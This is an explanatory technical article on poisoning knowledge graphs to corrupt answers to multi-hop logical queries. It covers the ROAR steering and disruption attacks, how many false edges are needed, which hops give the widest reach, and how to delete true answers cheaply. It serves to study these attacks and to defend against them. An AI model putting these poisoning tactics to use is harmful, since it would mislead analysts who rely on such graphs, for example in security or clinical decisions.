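# Adversarial perturbation of knowledge graphs used for multi-hop and complex logical query answering

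## Knowledge graphs, logical queries and the systems that answer them

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each stored as a labelled edge between two entities. Organisations use knowledge graphs for information retrieval, drug research, clinical decisions and the investigation of cyberattacks. Adversarial perturbation of a knowledge graph means adding false edges or removing true ones to change the answers that a system computes from it. Most research on these attacks concerns link prediction, the task of ranking the entities that could complete one missing edge. Questions that need several logical steps have received far less attention, and nearly all the direct evidence on them comes from one line of experiments called ROAR (Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations). Researchers have not settled whether answers to such questions are easier to corrupt than predictions of a single link,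 or where in the graph a false edge does the most harm.

### A question and a small graph

*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023), the later of the two ROAR papers, uses a question a security analyst might ask: "how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks?" BusyBox is a bundle of small Unix tools found on many routers and cameras. A DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack floods a machine with traffic from many others.

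We can run the question on the graph below, which has ten edges. Each edge is a triple of a first entity, a relation and a second entity.

| First entity | Relation | Second entity |
|---|---|---|
| BusyBox | target-by | Mirai |
| BusyBox | target-by | Brickerbot |
| web-framework | target-by | Miori |
| DDoS | launch-by | Mirai |
| PDoS | launch-by | Brickerbot |
| RCE | launch-by | Miori |
| Mirai | mitigate-by | credential-reset |
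| Miori | mitigate-by | credential-reset |
| Miori | mitigate-by | software-update |
| Brickerbot | mitigate-by | firmware-restore |

Mirai, Brickerbot and Miori are malware. PDoS is permanent denial of service, which leaves the device unusable, and RCE is remote code execution. Seven of the edges follow examples from Xi and colleagues, and the three involving web-framework, software-update and firmware-restore are made up for illustration. Mirai and Brickerbot both target BusyBox, but only Mirai launches DDoS attacks.

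As a formula, with r(a, b) standing for an edge labelled r from a to b, the analyst's question reads:

V? . ∃V : target-by(BusyBox, V) ∧ launch-by(DDoS, V) ∧ mitigate-by(V, V?)

An entity V? answers this query if there is some V for which all three edges hold. BusyBox and DDoS are the anchors, the entities named in the query. V is an intermediate variable, the unnamed malware, and V? is the target. In a diagram of the query, arrows from BusyBox and DDoS meet at V, and a third arrow runs from V to V?. *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) required such diagrams to contain no loops, to start at the anchors and to end only at the target, and most later work kept this rule.

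Two operations are enough to answer it. Let N(v, r) be the set of entities that an edge labelled r reaches from v. Then

project(S, r) = the union of N(v, r) over all v in S

intersect(S₁, …, Sₙ) = S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

On the toy graph the computation runs as follows.

1. project({BusyBox}, target-by) = {Mirai, Brickerbot}
2. project({DDoS}, launch-by) = {Mirai}
3. intersect({Mirai, Brickerbot}, {Mirai}) = {Mirai}
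4. project({Mirai}, mitigate-by) = {credential-reset}

Researchers name queries by shape, with p for a projection and i for an intersection. The analyst's question intersects two sets and then makes one projection, so its type is 2i1p. Older papers write "ip" for 2i1p and "pi" for 1p2i. Some examples below follow an edge backwards, which is common practice. *Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020), for instance, added an inverse for every relation before sampling queries.

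| Type | Question on the toy graph | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | What launches DDoS? | Mirai |
| 2p | What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox? | credential-reset, firmware-restore |
| 3p | Which malware shares a mitigation with whatever launches DDoS? | Mirai, Miori |
| 2i | What targets BusyBox and launches DDoS? | Mirai |
| 3i | What targets BusyBox, launches DDoS and yields to credential-reset? | Mirai |
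| 2i1p | What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS? | credential-reset |
| 1p2i | What mitigates both Miori and some malware that targets BusyBox? | credential-reset |

A 1p query is equivalent to link prediction. Full query languages also have "or", which becomes a union of sets, and "not". *Similarity-Constrained Reweighting for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2026) defines queries with several free variables, any of which the user may pick as the target. *Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries* (2026) presents a framework that returns whole tuples of entities, but the number of candidate tuples grows exponentially with their length. Research on attacks has considered only queries with a single target and no connective other than "and".

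### Missing edges and ranked answers

Exact matching can use only the edges stored in the graph. If the edge from DDoS to Mirai is removed from the toy graph, steps 2 and 3 both return the empty set and the query has no answer, even though the facts about Mirai have not changed. Real graphs have many such gaps because people build them automatically or by crowdsourcing. The field therefore makes the open-world assumption, which means that an edge absent from the graph may still be true.

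Link prediction infers missing edges using a scoring function φ(a, r, b), which a model learns from the stored edges and can apply to any triple, stored or not. TransE, one of the simplest models, represents every entity as a point and every relation as a displacement. To find what launches DDoS, it adds the launch-by displacement to the DDoS point and looks for entities near the result. Mirai may be among them even if the graph has no edge linking it to DDoS, if its other edges resemble those of malware known to launch such attacks. ComplEx, which several of the systems described below use for link prediction, uses vectors of complex numbers and can represent relations that hold in only one direction.

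The incompleteness of knowledge graphs is a better reason to use learned systems than the claim, made in many papers, that exact matching takes time exponential in the size of the query. *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors* (Yin, Wang and Song, 2023) showed that for the tree-shaped queries in the usual benchmarks, on a complete graph, the time grows only linearly with the number of terms in the query and at most quadratically with the number of entities that take part in a relation. Another option is to predict every missing edge first and then match exactly, but *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues, 2020) argues that the completed graph would be far denser and would need intractable time and memory.

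A learned system returns a ranking of entities where exact matching returns a set, so researchers score it by where the right answer lands. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by that rank, and Hits@5 is the share of cases in which the rank is five or better. Suppose the right answers to four queries come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th. Then

MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/10) / 4 = 0.4625

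Hits@5 = 3/4 = 0.75

Both metrics run from 0 to 1, though many tables print them as percentages. MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. A fall from 1st to 2nd place lowers a query's score by 0.5, while a fall from 10th to 11th lowers it by less than 0.01. When a query has several right answers, the usual protocol ranks each one against the wrong entities only, so that right answers do not push each other down. Ren and colleagues also average within each query before averaging across queries, so that a few broad queries with hundreds of answers do not dominate the overall score.

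### Query embedding

The first family of systems turns the whole query into a point or region in vector space and returns the entities nearest to it. Hamilton and colleagues began it with GQE (graph query embeddings). Each entity has a vector. Projection along a relation r multiplies the current query vector q by a matrix learned for that relation, and intersection passes the vectors of the branches through a small neural network, pools them with a mean or a minimum, and applies one more matrix:

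P(q, r) = Rᵣ q

I(q₁, …, qₙ) = W · pool(NN(q₁), …, NN(qₙ))

The score of a candidate answer is the cosine similarity between its vector and the final query vector. The procedure has the same four steps as the exact computation, with a vector in place of each set.

A single point represents a set of answers poorly, since the set can contain hundreds of entities. Ren and colleagues replaced the point with a box that has a centre and, in each dimension, an offset giving its half-width. An anchor is a box of size zero. Projection adds the relation's centre and offset to those of the box, so boxes can only grow along a path. Intersection averages the centres, using weights from a neural network, and shrinks the smallest offset.

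A one-dimensional example with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose BusyBox is at 0, DDoS at 1, Mirai at 3, Brickerbot at 5, credential-reset at 8 and firmware-restore at 10. If target-by has centre 4 and offset 2, the BusyBox branch becomes the interval from 2 to 6, which contains Mirai and Brickerbot. If launch-by has centre 1.5 and offset 1, the DDoS branch becomes the interval from 1.5 to 3.5, which contains only Mirai. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the two centres and a shrinking factor of 0.6, the intersection is centred on 2.8 and runs from 2.2 to 3.4, which still contains Mirai. Adding mitigate-by, with centre 5 and offset 0.5, moves the box to the interval from 6.7 to 8.9.

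The distance from an entity to the box is its distance outside the box plus α times its distance inside, where α is between 0 and 1. When α is 0.2, credential-reset is 0.04 away and firmware-restore is 1.32 away, so credential-reset ranks first. The graph affects the ranking only through the positions that training gave to entities and relations, because the computation doesn't look up any stored edges.

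That training uses query-answer pairs sampled from the graph itself. Hamilton and colleagues removed 10% of the edges and drew a million queries with two edges and a million with three from the remainder. For each query they picked the answer first and walked outwards from it to the anchors, which guarantees that every sampled query has an answer. Training then raises the score of a right answer v⁺ above that of a wrong entity v⁻ by minimising

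max(0, 1 − score(q, v⁺) + score(q, v⁻))

Some of the wrong entities are deliberately chosen to be hard. They satisfy one branch of an intersection but fail another, as Brickerbot does in the running example. Query2Box uses a different loss for the same purpose, which pulls right answers to within a fixed margin of the box and pushes wrong ones beyond that margin. The test counts only answers that need at least one edge that was absent during training.

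Training on multi-step queries makes a large difference to how well these systems perform. When Ren and colleagues trained a version of Query2Box only on single links, its Hits@3 for 3p queries on the FB15k benchmark fell from 0.300 to 0.173. This matters for attacks because a false edge already in the graph when training queries are sampled also produces false training pairs.

GQE and Query2Box cannot express "not". BetaE, their best-known successor, represents entities and queries as Beta distributions, each defined between 0 and 1 by two parameters. According to *Exploring the Paradigm Shift from Grounding to Skolemization for Complex Query Answering* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), BetaE projects with a neural network, intersects by a weighted combination of distributions, and negates by taking reciprocals of the parameters. It then ranks answers by a standard measure of the divergence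 between the entity and query distributions.

### Scored links

Continuous query decomposition (CQD), developed by Arakelyan and colleagues, breaks a query into its edges. It uses an ordinary link predictor to give each edge a score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores with a t-norm, a version of "and" for degrees of truth. The two common choices are the minimum and the product.

Suppose the DDoS edge is missing from the toy graph and the predictor gives it a score of 0.4, compared with 0.9 for BusyBox to Mirai and 0.95 for Mirai to credential-reset. The path through Mirai then scores 0.342 if we multiply the edge scores, or 0.4 if we take the lowest. A path through Brickerbot to firmware-restore, with edge scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.95, scores 0.0855 or 0.1. The correct answer, credential-reset, ranks higher by either method despite the missing edge, and a reader can see from the edge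 scores which link was doubtful.

Trying every entity for every intermediate variable would take too long, so CQD uses a beam search that keeps only the k best candidates at each variable. A second version instead adjusts a vector for each variable, without tying it to a particular entity, until the combined score stops rising. Neither version needs training on complex queries, yet CQD improved Hits@3 by a relative 8% to 40% over the query embedding methods of its day. This suggests that a system can answer multi-step queries without first seeing millions of them.

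### Systems that read the stored graph

CQD scores edges with the predictor alone, so it can give a stored edge a mediocre score. QTO and FIT also retrieve the stored edges when they answer. For each relation, FIT, by Yin and colleagues, builds a table that gives every pair of entities a truth value between 0 and 1. Each row covers one first entity. FIT turns the predictor's scores for that row into shares that sum to 1, then multiplies the whole row so that the values of its stored edges sum to the number of stored edges, and caps any value above 1 at 1. If Mirai has a share of 0.5 in the DDoS row and is the only stored entry, the factor is 2, so Mirai rises to 1 and a Brickerbot share of 0.1 rises to 0.2. FIT then propagates these truth values through the query step by step with t-norms. QTO similarly searches for the best overall assignment, without a beam.

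GNN-QE and UltraQuery also use the graph when answering a query, but they do so through a graph neural network, a model that passes numbers along stored edges from neighbour to neighbour. The network carries out each projection on a fuzzy set, in which every entity has a degree of membership. UltraQuery learns no vectors for particular entities or relations, so it can be applied to a new graph without retraining, but it then depends on whatever edges that graph contains. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) classes QTO and FIT as hybrid and the two graph-network systems as neural. This difference matters less to an attacker than the fact that, in all four, a new edge can affect an answer at query time without any retraining.

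### Present standing of the families

GQE, Query2Box and BetaE are no longer competitive, though newer systems still use their operators. QTO led on most query types in the older benchmarks. Gregucci and colleagues rebuilt those benchmarks because most of the test answers required predicting only one missing link. On the new versions, no system led on most query types.

Lu and colleagues then compared two kinds of system. Grounding systems, which include CQD's beam search, GNN-QE, UltraQuery, QTO and FIT, try actual entities for each intermediate variable. Skolemizing systems, which include all query embeddings, compute a stand-in for the variable from whatever precedes it in the query. On the old FB15k-237 benchmark (a cleaned-up successor of FB15k), grounding systems averaged an MRR of 0.221 and Skolemizing systems 0.196. On the rebuilt benchmark the order reversed, with grounding systems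 at 0.090 and Skolemizing systems at 0.107. Each average covers only three systems, and the 0.107 drops to 0.099 without Lu and colleagues' own system. ConE, the only system in the comparison that still uses geometric regions as Query2Box does, scored 0.085 on the rebuilt benchmark, below both QTO and GNN-QE, so the reversal does not show an advantage for region-based embeddings.

Other systems rely on language models. PPMT, which Lu and colleagues class as a Skolemizing method, writes the query out as a sequence and has a language model turn it into an embedding, but it cannot handle "not". Newer systems give the language model a larger role. *ROG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a logical query into single operations and has a language model answer each from a retrieved neighbourhood of the graph, storing the intermediate answer sets for reuse. It beat strong embedding systems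 on the standard benchmarks, with the largest gains on complex queries and those containing "not". *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) combines ComplEx with a language model to answer multi-hop questions when facts along the chain are missing. To address the build-up of errors along a chain, *ConRAD* (2026) lets the user specify what share of the true answers the system must find, then sets a cut-off for each operation to meet that target.

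In the ROAR experiments, Xi and colleagues attacked systems built on Query2Box, GQE and KG2E, an embedding model that represents entities as Gaussian distributions. They did not test any of the newer designs described above.

### What an attacker wants, does and knows

An attacker picks a set of queries to corrupt and usually wants all other queries to go on working, since a system that fails everywhere attracts attention. In a steering attack the aim is one chosen wrong answer. Xi and colleagues mark the queries under attack with a trigger pattern, for example

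BusyBox —target-by→ V —mitigate-by→ V?

and choose credential-reset as the answer that every query containing the pattern should return. For Mirai that advice is correct. An analyst who asks about malware that targets BusyBox and launches PDoS attacks is dealing with Brickerbot, against which a credential reset does nothing. In a disruption attack any wrong answer will do.

A steering attack succeeds when MRR and Hits@5 rise for the attacker's answer, whereas a disruption attack succeeds when they fall for the correct answer. For example, if the attacker's answer, credential-reset, ranked 10th, 20th, 25th and 50th for four PDoS queries on a full-sized graph, and a steering attack lifted it to 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th, its MRR would rise from about 0.05 to 0.46 and its Hits@5 from 0 to 0.75.

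The word "targeted" refers to opposite aims in the two ROAR papers. In the preprint, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021) call steering "targeted" and disruption "untargeted". The version that Xi and colleagues published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023 calls steering "backdoor" and disruption "targeted". Quoting figures from one paper using the other's terms will therefore mislead readers.

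An attacker can add edges to the graph or remove them. Removing DDoS —launch-by→ Mirai leaves the analyst's question without an exact answer, while adding DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot gives it a second, wrong answer. ROAR only adds edges, up to a set number of false facts. A variant of ROAR leaves the graph unchanged and plants misleading evidence, so that the analyst adds extra conditions to the query.

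Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. The 2021 preprint classifies them by whether the attacker knows the encoder, which assigns vectors to entities, and the operators, which perform projection and intersection. These four combinations of knowledge, each paired with one of three means (false facts, altered queries or both), give twelve kinds of attack. The 2023 paper adds knowledge of the graph and of the queries. Its attacker has a surrogate graph, which is a partial copy of the real one, and knows the general type of embedding, such as boxes or plain vectors, but not the exact model, the training queries or the questions that users will ask.

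## What one false edge can do when queries are answered exactly

Exact matching uses no training or scores, so the effect of a false edge follows from the definitions of projection and intersection alone. Ordinary graph databases answer queries by exact matching, and QTO and FIT partly do.

### Adding edges, removing edges and "not"

Suppose a graph G′ contains every edge of G and perhaps some more. The set N(v, r) is then at least as large in G′ as in G, for any entity v and relation r. Projecting from a larger set gives a result that includes the old one, and so does intersecting larger sets or taking their union. Applying this at every step of a query q gives

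if G ⊆ G′, then q(G) ⊆ q(G′)

Database theorists call a query monotone if adding edges to the graph never removes any of its answers. Every query that uses only "and", "or" and unnamed intermediate entities is monotone, so an added edge can give it false answers but can't remove true ones. Deleting an edge can only remove answers, including true ones.

This limits an attacker who can only add edges. Adding DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot to the toy graph adds firmware-restore to the answers to the analyst's question but doesn't remove credential-reset. To replace one answer with another, the attacker would also have to delete an edge. ROAR's disruption attacks work without deletions only because a learned system ranks entities, so a correct answer can fall in the ranking.

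"Not" breaks the rule. Take the query type 2in, which has one positive and one negated condition, and ask what targets BusyBox but does not launch DDoS attacks:

V? . target-by(BusyBox, V?) ∧ ¬launch-by(DDoS, V?)

| Change to the toy graph | Exact answer |
|---|---|
| None | Brickerbot |
| Add DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot | none |
| Add BusyBox —target-by→ Miori | Brickerbot, Miori |
| Delete DDoS —launch-by→ Mirai | Mirai, Brickerbot |
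| Delete BusyBox —target-by→ Brickerbot | none |

Adding one edge removed the only true answer, and deleting one edge created a false answer. The false answer can also appear without an attacker, because exact matching treats a missing edge as false. If the graph never recorded that Mirai launches DDoS attacks, the query returns Mirai by mistake.

Inserting or deleting a single fact can also change the answer under more elaborate rules. Thapa (2026), in *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation*, describes a policy that approves an eligible applicant unless the application is blocked by a recorded violation or an uncleared high-risk flag. A clearance always clears the flag, but an audit clears it only if the application is not blocked. For an eligible, high-risk, audited applicant, whether the application is blocked depends on whether the flag is cleared, and vice versa,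 so the approval is undefined. Inserting a clearance or deleting the high-risk flag makes the approval true, while inserting a violation or deleting the audit makes it false. The benchmark queries contain no such circular dependencies, so their exact answers are never undefined.

### Insertion cost

The insertion cost of an entity is the smallest number of false edges that make it an answer to a given query. *The Complexity of Finding Missing Answer Repairs* (Comer and Tannen, 2026) studies the database counterpart of this problem, which is to find the smallest set of insertions and deletions that makes a missing tuple an answer to a query. For a monotone query, the smallest set contains only insertions. If a repair exists, it needs at most one insertion for each positive condition in the query and one deletion for each negated condition. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for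 Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) had already noted that, for a query with m conditions, a missing fact needs at most m − 1 others to produce a missing answer. A 2i1p query has three conditions, so three false edges are always enough, regardless of the size of the graph.

The usual number is lower. For tree-shaped queries we can calculate it by recursion, which follows directly from the definitions and is not a published formula. Let miss(u, r, v) be 0 if the graph has the edge r(u, v) and 1 if it does not. Then

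cost(anchor e, v) = 0 if v = e, otherwise ∞

cost(project(Q, r), v) = the minimum over u of cost(Q, u) + miss(u, r, v)

cost(intersect(Q₁, …, Qₙ), v) = cost(Q₁, v) + … + cost(Qₙ, v)

Suppose an attacker wants firmware-restore to be an answer to the analyst's question. Mirai already meets the conditions on the unnamed malware but has no edge to firmware-restore, so the attacker would have to add one. Brickerbot has that edge but lacks the DDoS edge, so it also needs one insertion. Miori needs three: two to meet the conditions and one to reach firmware-restore. The minimum is therefore one insertion, and the attacker can use either Mirai's missing edge or Brickerbot's.

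The recursion gives the exact number of false edges needed when no relation occurs twice in the query. If a relation repeats, one false edge can sometimes satisfy two conditions, so the recursion gives only an upper bound. In the toy examples below, this sharing never reduces the number needed.

| Type | Wrong answer | False edges that are enough | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | Brickerbot | DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot | 1 |
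| 2p | software-update | Mirai —mitigate-by→ software-update | 1 |
| 3p | Brickerbot | Brickerbot —mitigate-by→ credential-reset | 1 |
| 2i | Brickerbot | DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot | 1 |
| 2i | Miori | BusyBox —target-by→ Miori; DDoS —launch-by→ Miori | 2 |
| 3i | Brickerbot | DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot; Brickerbot —mitigate-by→ credential-reset | 2 |
| 2i1p | software-update | Mirai —mitigate-by→ software-update | 1 |
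| 1p2i | firmware-restore | Miori —mitigate-by→ firmware-restore | 1 |

An attacker can add a wrong answer to a path query of any length with one false edge, provided that the set before the last hop is not empty. The edge links any entity in that set to the wrong answer. If the query ends in an intersection, the attacker needs one false edge for each condition that the wrong answer fails, so extra conditions on the answer itself protect the query. Extra conditions on an intermediate entity do not protect it, because the attacker can link the wrong answer to an entity that already meets them, as in a 2i1p query.

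Gaps in the graph can increase the number of edges an attacker must add. Without the edge from DDoS to Mirai, no malware satisfies both of the analyst's conditions, so making software-update an answer takes two added edges instead of one. One of the two could be the missing true edge. This matters for benchmarks because their test answers depend on at least one edge that the training graph lacks, which leaves some of those queries with an empty set before the last hop.

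Comer and Tannen show that, for any fixed query, a search through all small repairs finds the smallest set of facts to insert in time polynomial in the size of the database. If the query can be arbitrarily long, the problem becomes NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Their proof uses repeated relations to encode the set cover problem, in which the aim is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. Each item becomes a condition of the query, and each inserted fact selects one set, which can satisfy many conditions. The queries in the table are far too short for this complexity to hinder an attacker.

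### What else the edge changes

Edges with the same insertion cost can have different side effects. DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot makes Brickerbot pass the analyst's intersection, so every mitigation stored for Brickerbot becomes an answer. The toy graph has only firmware-restore, but if it listed ten mitigations, all ten would enter at once. Mirai —mitigate-by→ firmware-restore adds that one mitigation and no other. Running both edges through the seven example questions from the toy graph gives these false answers:

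| Type | Added by DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot | Added by Mirai —mitigate-by→ firmware-restore |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | Brickerbot | none |
| 2p | none | none |
| 3p | Brickerbot | Brickerbot |
| 2i | Brickerbot | none |
| 3i | none | none |
| 2i1p | firmware-restore | firmware-restore |
| 1p2i | none | none |

An attacker with a trigger pattern must instead make one wrong answer appear in many queries. In the earlier steering example, where that answer is credential-reset, the single edge Brickerbot —mitigate-by→ credential-reset is enough for both DDoS and PDoS questions on the toy graph. On a graph with 40 kinds of BusyBox malware, where credential-reset mitigates only Mirai, the same method takes 39 edges. The attacker could instead make Mirai satisfy every condition. If users ask about five kinds of attack, that takes four false launch-by edges, and credential-reset then appears in every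 answer through Mirai. These are simple counts on invented graphs. Comer and Tannen leave repairs that must add several missing answers at once for future work.

### Reach

We can call the number of false anchor-answer pairs that an edge creates its reach. Take a path query of n hops and put a false edge from u to v at hop i. The edge affects a query only if the anchor leads to u in the i − 1 hops before it, and it adds only answers to which v leads in the n − i hops after it. This gives

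reach ≤ (anchors that reach u) × (answers reachable from v)

It is an upper limit because some of these pairs may already be true answers by another route.

The limit is exact for a 3p query on a regular graph in which every entity has three incoming and three outgoing edges at each hop, and different paths never meet.

| False edge at | Queries affected | False answers in each | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
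| Hop 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Hop 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hop 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

In general, if each entity has b incoming and b outgoing edges, the total is bⁱ⁻¹ × bⁿ⁻ⁱ = bⁿ⁻¹, which does not depend on i. An attacker who wants to hide one user's correct answer among many wrong ones would choose the first hop, while one who wants the same wrong answer to appear in many people's results would choose the last.

The comparison with link prediction depends on what we count. On this graph, a false edge creates one false answer to 1p queries and nine to 3p queries. But each anchor also has 27 true answers at three hops, compared with three at one hop, so the false answers make up the same share of the total. Answers to longer queries do depend on more edges, any of which could be false. If a small share ε of the edges at every hop is false, roughly 3ε of the answers to a 3p query depend on at least one false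 edge. Longer queries also give an attacker more possible edges to add. Only one edge can make a chosen entity an answer to a 1p query, because the query names both the anchor and the relation. For a 3p query on the regular graph, any of nine possible edges at each hop would work, or 27 in all.

Real graphs are not regular, and hubs make the possible damage from a false edge differ between hops. Suppose ordinary entities have three edges in and three out, while a few hubs have 100 of each. A false first-hop edge into a hub can add up to 100 × 3 = 300 false answers to one query. A false last-hop edge out of a hub can add one false answer to as many as 300 queries. A false middle edge from one hub to another can create up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 anchor-answer pairs, because up to 100 anchors lead to the first hub and the second leads to up to 100 answers. Whether the anchor is a hub makes no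 difference at the first hop, since the edge affects only that anchor's query. These limits may be far too high for a real graph. Hubs already connect many anchors to many answers, so a large part of the 10,000 pairs could be true before the attack, and measured damage need not follow the same order.

A false edge in one branch of an intersection changes the answer only if the entity at its end also satisfies the other branches. Adding DDoS —launch-by→ Miori does not change the answer to the analyst's question, because Miori does not target BusyBox.

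The closest published measure is tuple sensitivity, defined in *Computing Local Sensitivities of Counting Queries with Joins* (2020) as the change in the number of rows a query returns when one tuple is added or removed. Local sensitivity is the largest such change over all possible tuples. In the paper's example, it is 4 because adding one tuple creates four new rows and no other change has a larger effect. If a query simply returns one table, local sensitivity is always 1, which matches the 1p case. Unlike reach, the measure counts two paths between the same anchor and answer separately, because the paper's queries return every variable.

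### Deletion and resilience

Removing an answer differs from adding one because an answer remains as long as any route to it does. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2015) defines the resilience of a yes-or-no query as the smallest number of tuples whose removal makes it false. To apply this to one answer, we fix that answer and ask whether it still satisfies the query.

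Meliou and colleagues queried the film database IMDB for the genres of films by directors named Burton, and one of the answers was Musical. Six films support that answer: Tim Burton's *Sweeney Todd*, two films by David Burton and three by Humphrey Burton. If only director and film records can be deleted, deleting the three directors removes Musical from the answers. Two deletions aren't enough, because each director is linked to Musical through different films. The resilience of Musical, meaning the smallest number of deletions that removes it, is therefore 3, whereas one false credit could add a new genre.

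A query's resilience is the smallest number of edge deletions that makes it false. For chain-like queries, we can compute it by arranging the stored edges in layers from the anchor to the answer and giving each edge a capacity of 1. Any set of deletions that makes the query false disconnects the anchor from the answer, so the smallest such set is a minimum cut, which standard maximum-flow algorithms find quickly.

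Hu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers*, use a three-hop example with ten edges:

- a1 → b1 → c1 → e1
- a2 → b2, after which b2 → c2 → e3 and b2 → c3 → e3
- a3 → b3 → c3 → e3, which shares its last edge with one of the a2 routes

Deleting c3 → e3 breaks two of the four paths but removes only one anchor-answer pair, because a2 still reaches e3 through c2. The only single deletion that separates a2 from e3 is a2 → b2, which both routes share. Deleting any one of the three edges on a3's path separates a3 from e3.

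The same reasoning gives the comparison of query types below. It holds when no relation repeats and the set before any last projection is not empty.

| Type | Edges to add for a chosen wrong answer | Edges to delete for a chosen right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | 1 | 1 |
| 2p | 1 | One for each intermediate entity that links anchor and answer |
| 3p | 1 | The minimum cut between anchor and answer |
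| 2i, 3i | One for each condition not met | 1 |
| 2i1p | 1 | One for each intermediate entity that meets both conditions and leads to the answer |
| 1p2i | One for each branch not met | 1 |

A final "and" makes false answers harder to add and true answers easier to remove, since breaking any one condition removes a true answer. Alternative routes through intermediate entities protect true answers against deletion but don't keep false ones out.

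### When the fewest deletions are hard to find

Freire and colleagues determined how hard resilience is to compute for every query in which no relation repeats. A query is linear if its conditions can be ordered so that each variable appears in an unbroken run. All path queries are linear, so minimum cuts can compute their resilience. The hard queries contain a triad, which is a set of three conditions such that any two are connected by a chain of shared variables that avoids the variables of the third. Before looking for triads, we set aside every condition whose variables include all those of another condition and at least one more, because deleting from the smaller condition is always at least as effective. If a triad remains, computing resilience is NP-complete. Otherwise, it takes polynomial time.

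The simplest hard case is the triangle R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, x). Benchmark queries contain no such loops, and all seven types in the toy examples are easy if their relations are distinct. Loop-free queries can still be hard. For example, suppose three two-hop branches, each from its own anchor, meet at an unnamed malware, and one more hop leads to its mitigation. With the anchors and the mitigation fixed, the first hops of the three branches form a triad, so the problem is NP-complete by the 2015 criterion.

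Resilience can be harder to compute when a query repeats a relation. In *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2019) proved that the problem is NP-complete even for R(x, y), R(y, z), which asks whether the graph contains any two-hop chain of one relation, with both ends free. When the query fixes both the anchor and the answer, each intermediate entity provides a separate route (self-loops aside), so counting the routes gives the resilience.

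Bodirsky and Semanišinová (2026), in *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries*, proved that resilience is either polynomial or NP-complete for every query that uses a single binary relation, including queries with "or". They count repeated copies of an edge separately, as when a database stores one copy per source. Researchers have conjectured that the same division holds for queries with more relations, but nobody has proved it in general. The theorem therefore applies to a knowledge graph with hundreds of relations only when the query uses just one of them. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) gives a short proof that finding the fewest deletions is NP-hard for one fixed query without negation or recursion. The proof is by reduction from vertex cover, the problem of touching every edge of a graph with as few nodes as possible.

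Hu and colleagues study a version of the problem in which an attacker wants to remove at least k answers, no matter which, with the fewest deletions. They present it partly as a test of network robustness, in which a network is fragile if removing 1% of its links disrupts 80% of its paths. Some queries whose resilience is easy to compute become NP-hard in this version, and the three-hop path is one of them by their criterion.

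This hardness gives a knowledge graph little protection, because an attacker does not need to find the smallest possible set of deletions. A simple method is to find any surviving route to the answer, delete every edge on it, and repeat until no route is left. The routes found this way share no edges, and any successful attack must delete at least one edge from each, so the method deletes at most p times the minimum number of edges for a query with p conditions, or three times the minimum for a 2i1p query.

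## How a false edge passes through a learned model

Exact matching treats a false edge the same as a true one as soon as it enters the graph. In most learned systems, a false edge can affect answers only by changing a vector or a score, which many true edges also influence. The system's design determines how much the edge affects answers and whether it does so before the next training run.

| Systems | What the false edge changes | Retraining needed? | Attacked in ROAR? |
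|---|---|---|---|
| GQE, Query2Box | Positions of entities and the learned operators | Yes | Yes |
| CQD | Scores of single links | Yes | No |
| CQD-Hybrid, QTO, FIT | The false edge's own score, which becomes 1 | No | No |
| GNN-QE, UltraQuery | The routes along which the network passes numbers | No | No |

### Query embedding: one edge, many training examples

A query embedding model does not look up edges when it answers a query, so a false edge has no effect until the next training run. Xi and colleagues therefore assume in their 2021 preprint that the attacker adds the false facts to the graph before training. The next run may come soon, because these systems need constant updates to take in new knowledge.

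Suppose the false edge is DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot. Training now treats Brickerbot as a correct answer to "what launches DDoS?" and adjusts the DDoS vector, the Brickerbot vector and the launch-by operator to move the projection closer to Brickerbot. Training also used to push Brickerbot away from the query "what targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks?" because it was a hard negative, but the false edge makes it a correct answer, so training now pulls it closer.

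The same edge then turns up inside longer training queries. On the earlier regular graph, with three edges into and out of every entity, one false edge produces this many false query-answer pairs:

| Training query type | False pairs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | 1 | The false edge alone |
| 2p | 6 | 3 with the edge at each hop |
| 3p | 27 | 9 with the edge at each hop |
| 2i | 3 | The false edge plus one of three true edges into the same entity |
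| 3i | 3 | The false edge plus two of those three |

That makes 40 pairs, not counting those from the inverse of the false edge. A real training set contains only a sample of them. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) lists 149,689 training queries of each of these five types for FB15k-237, a graph with 272,115 training edges. One query of each type uses 11 edges in total, so with even sampling an average edge would help to build about six training queries. A false edge would also add false answers to some queries built around other edges.

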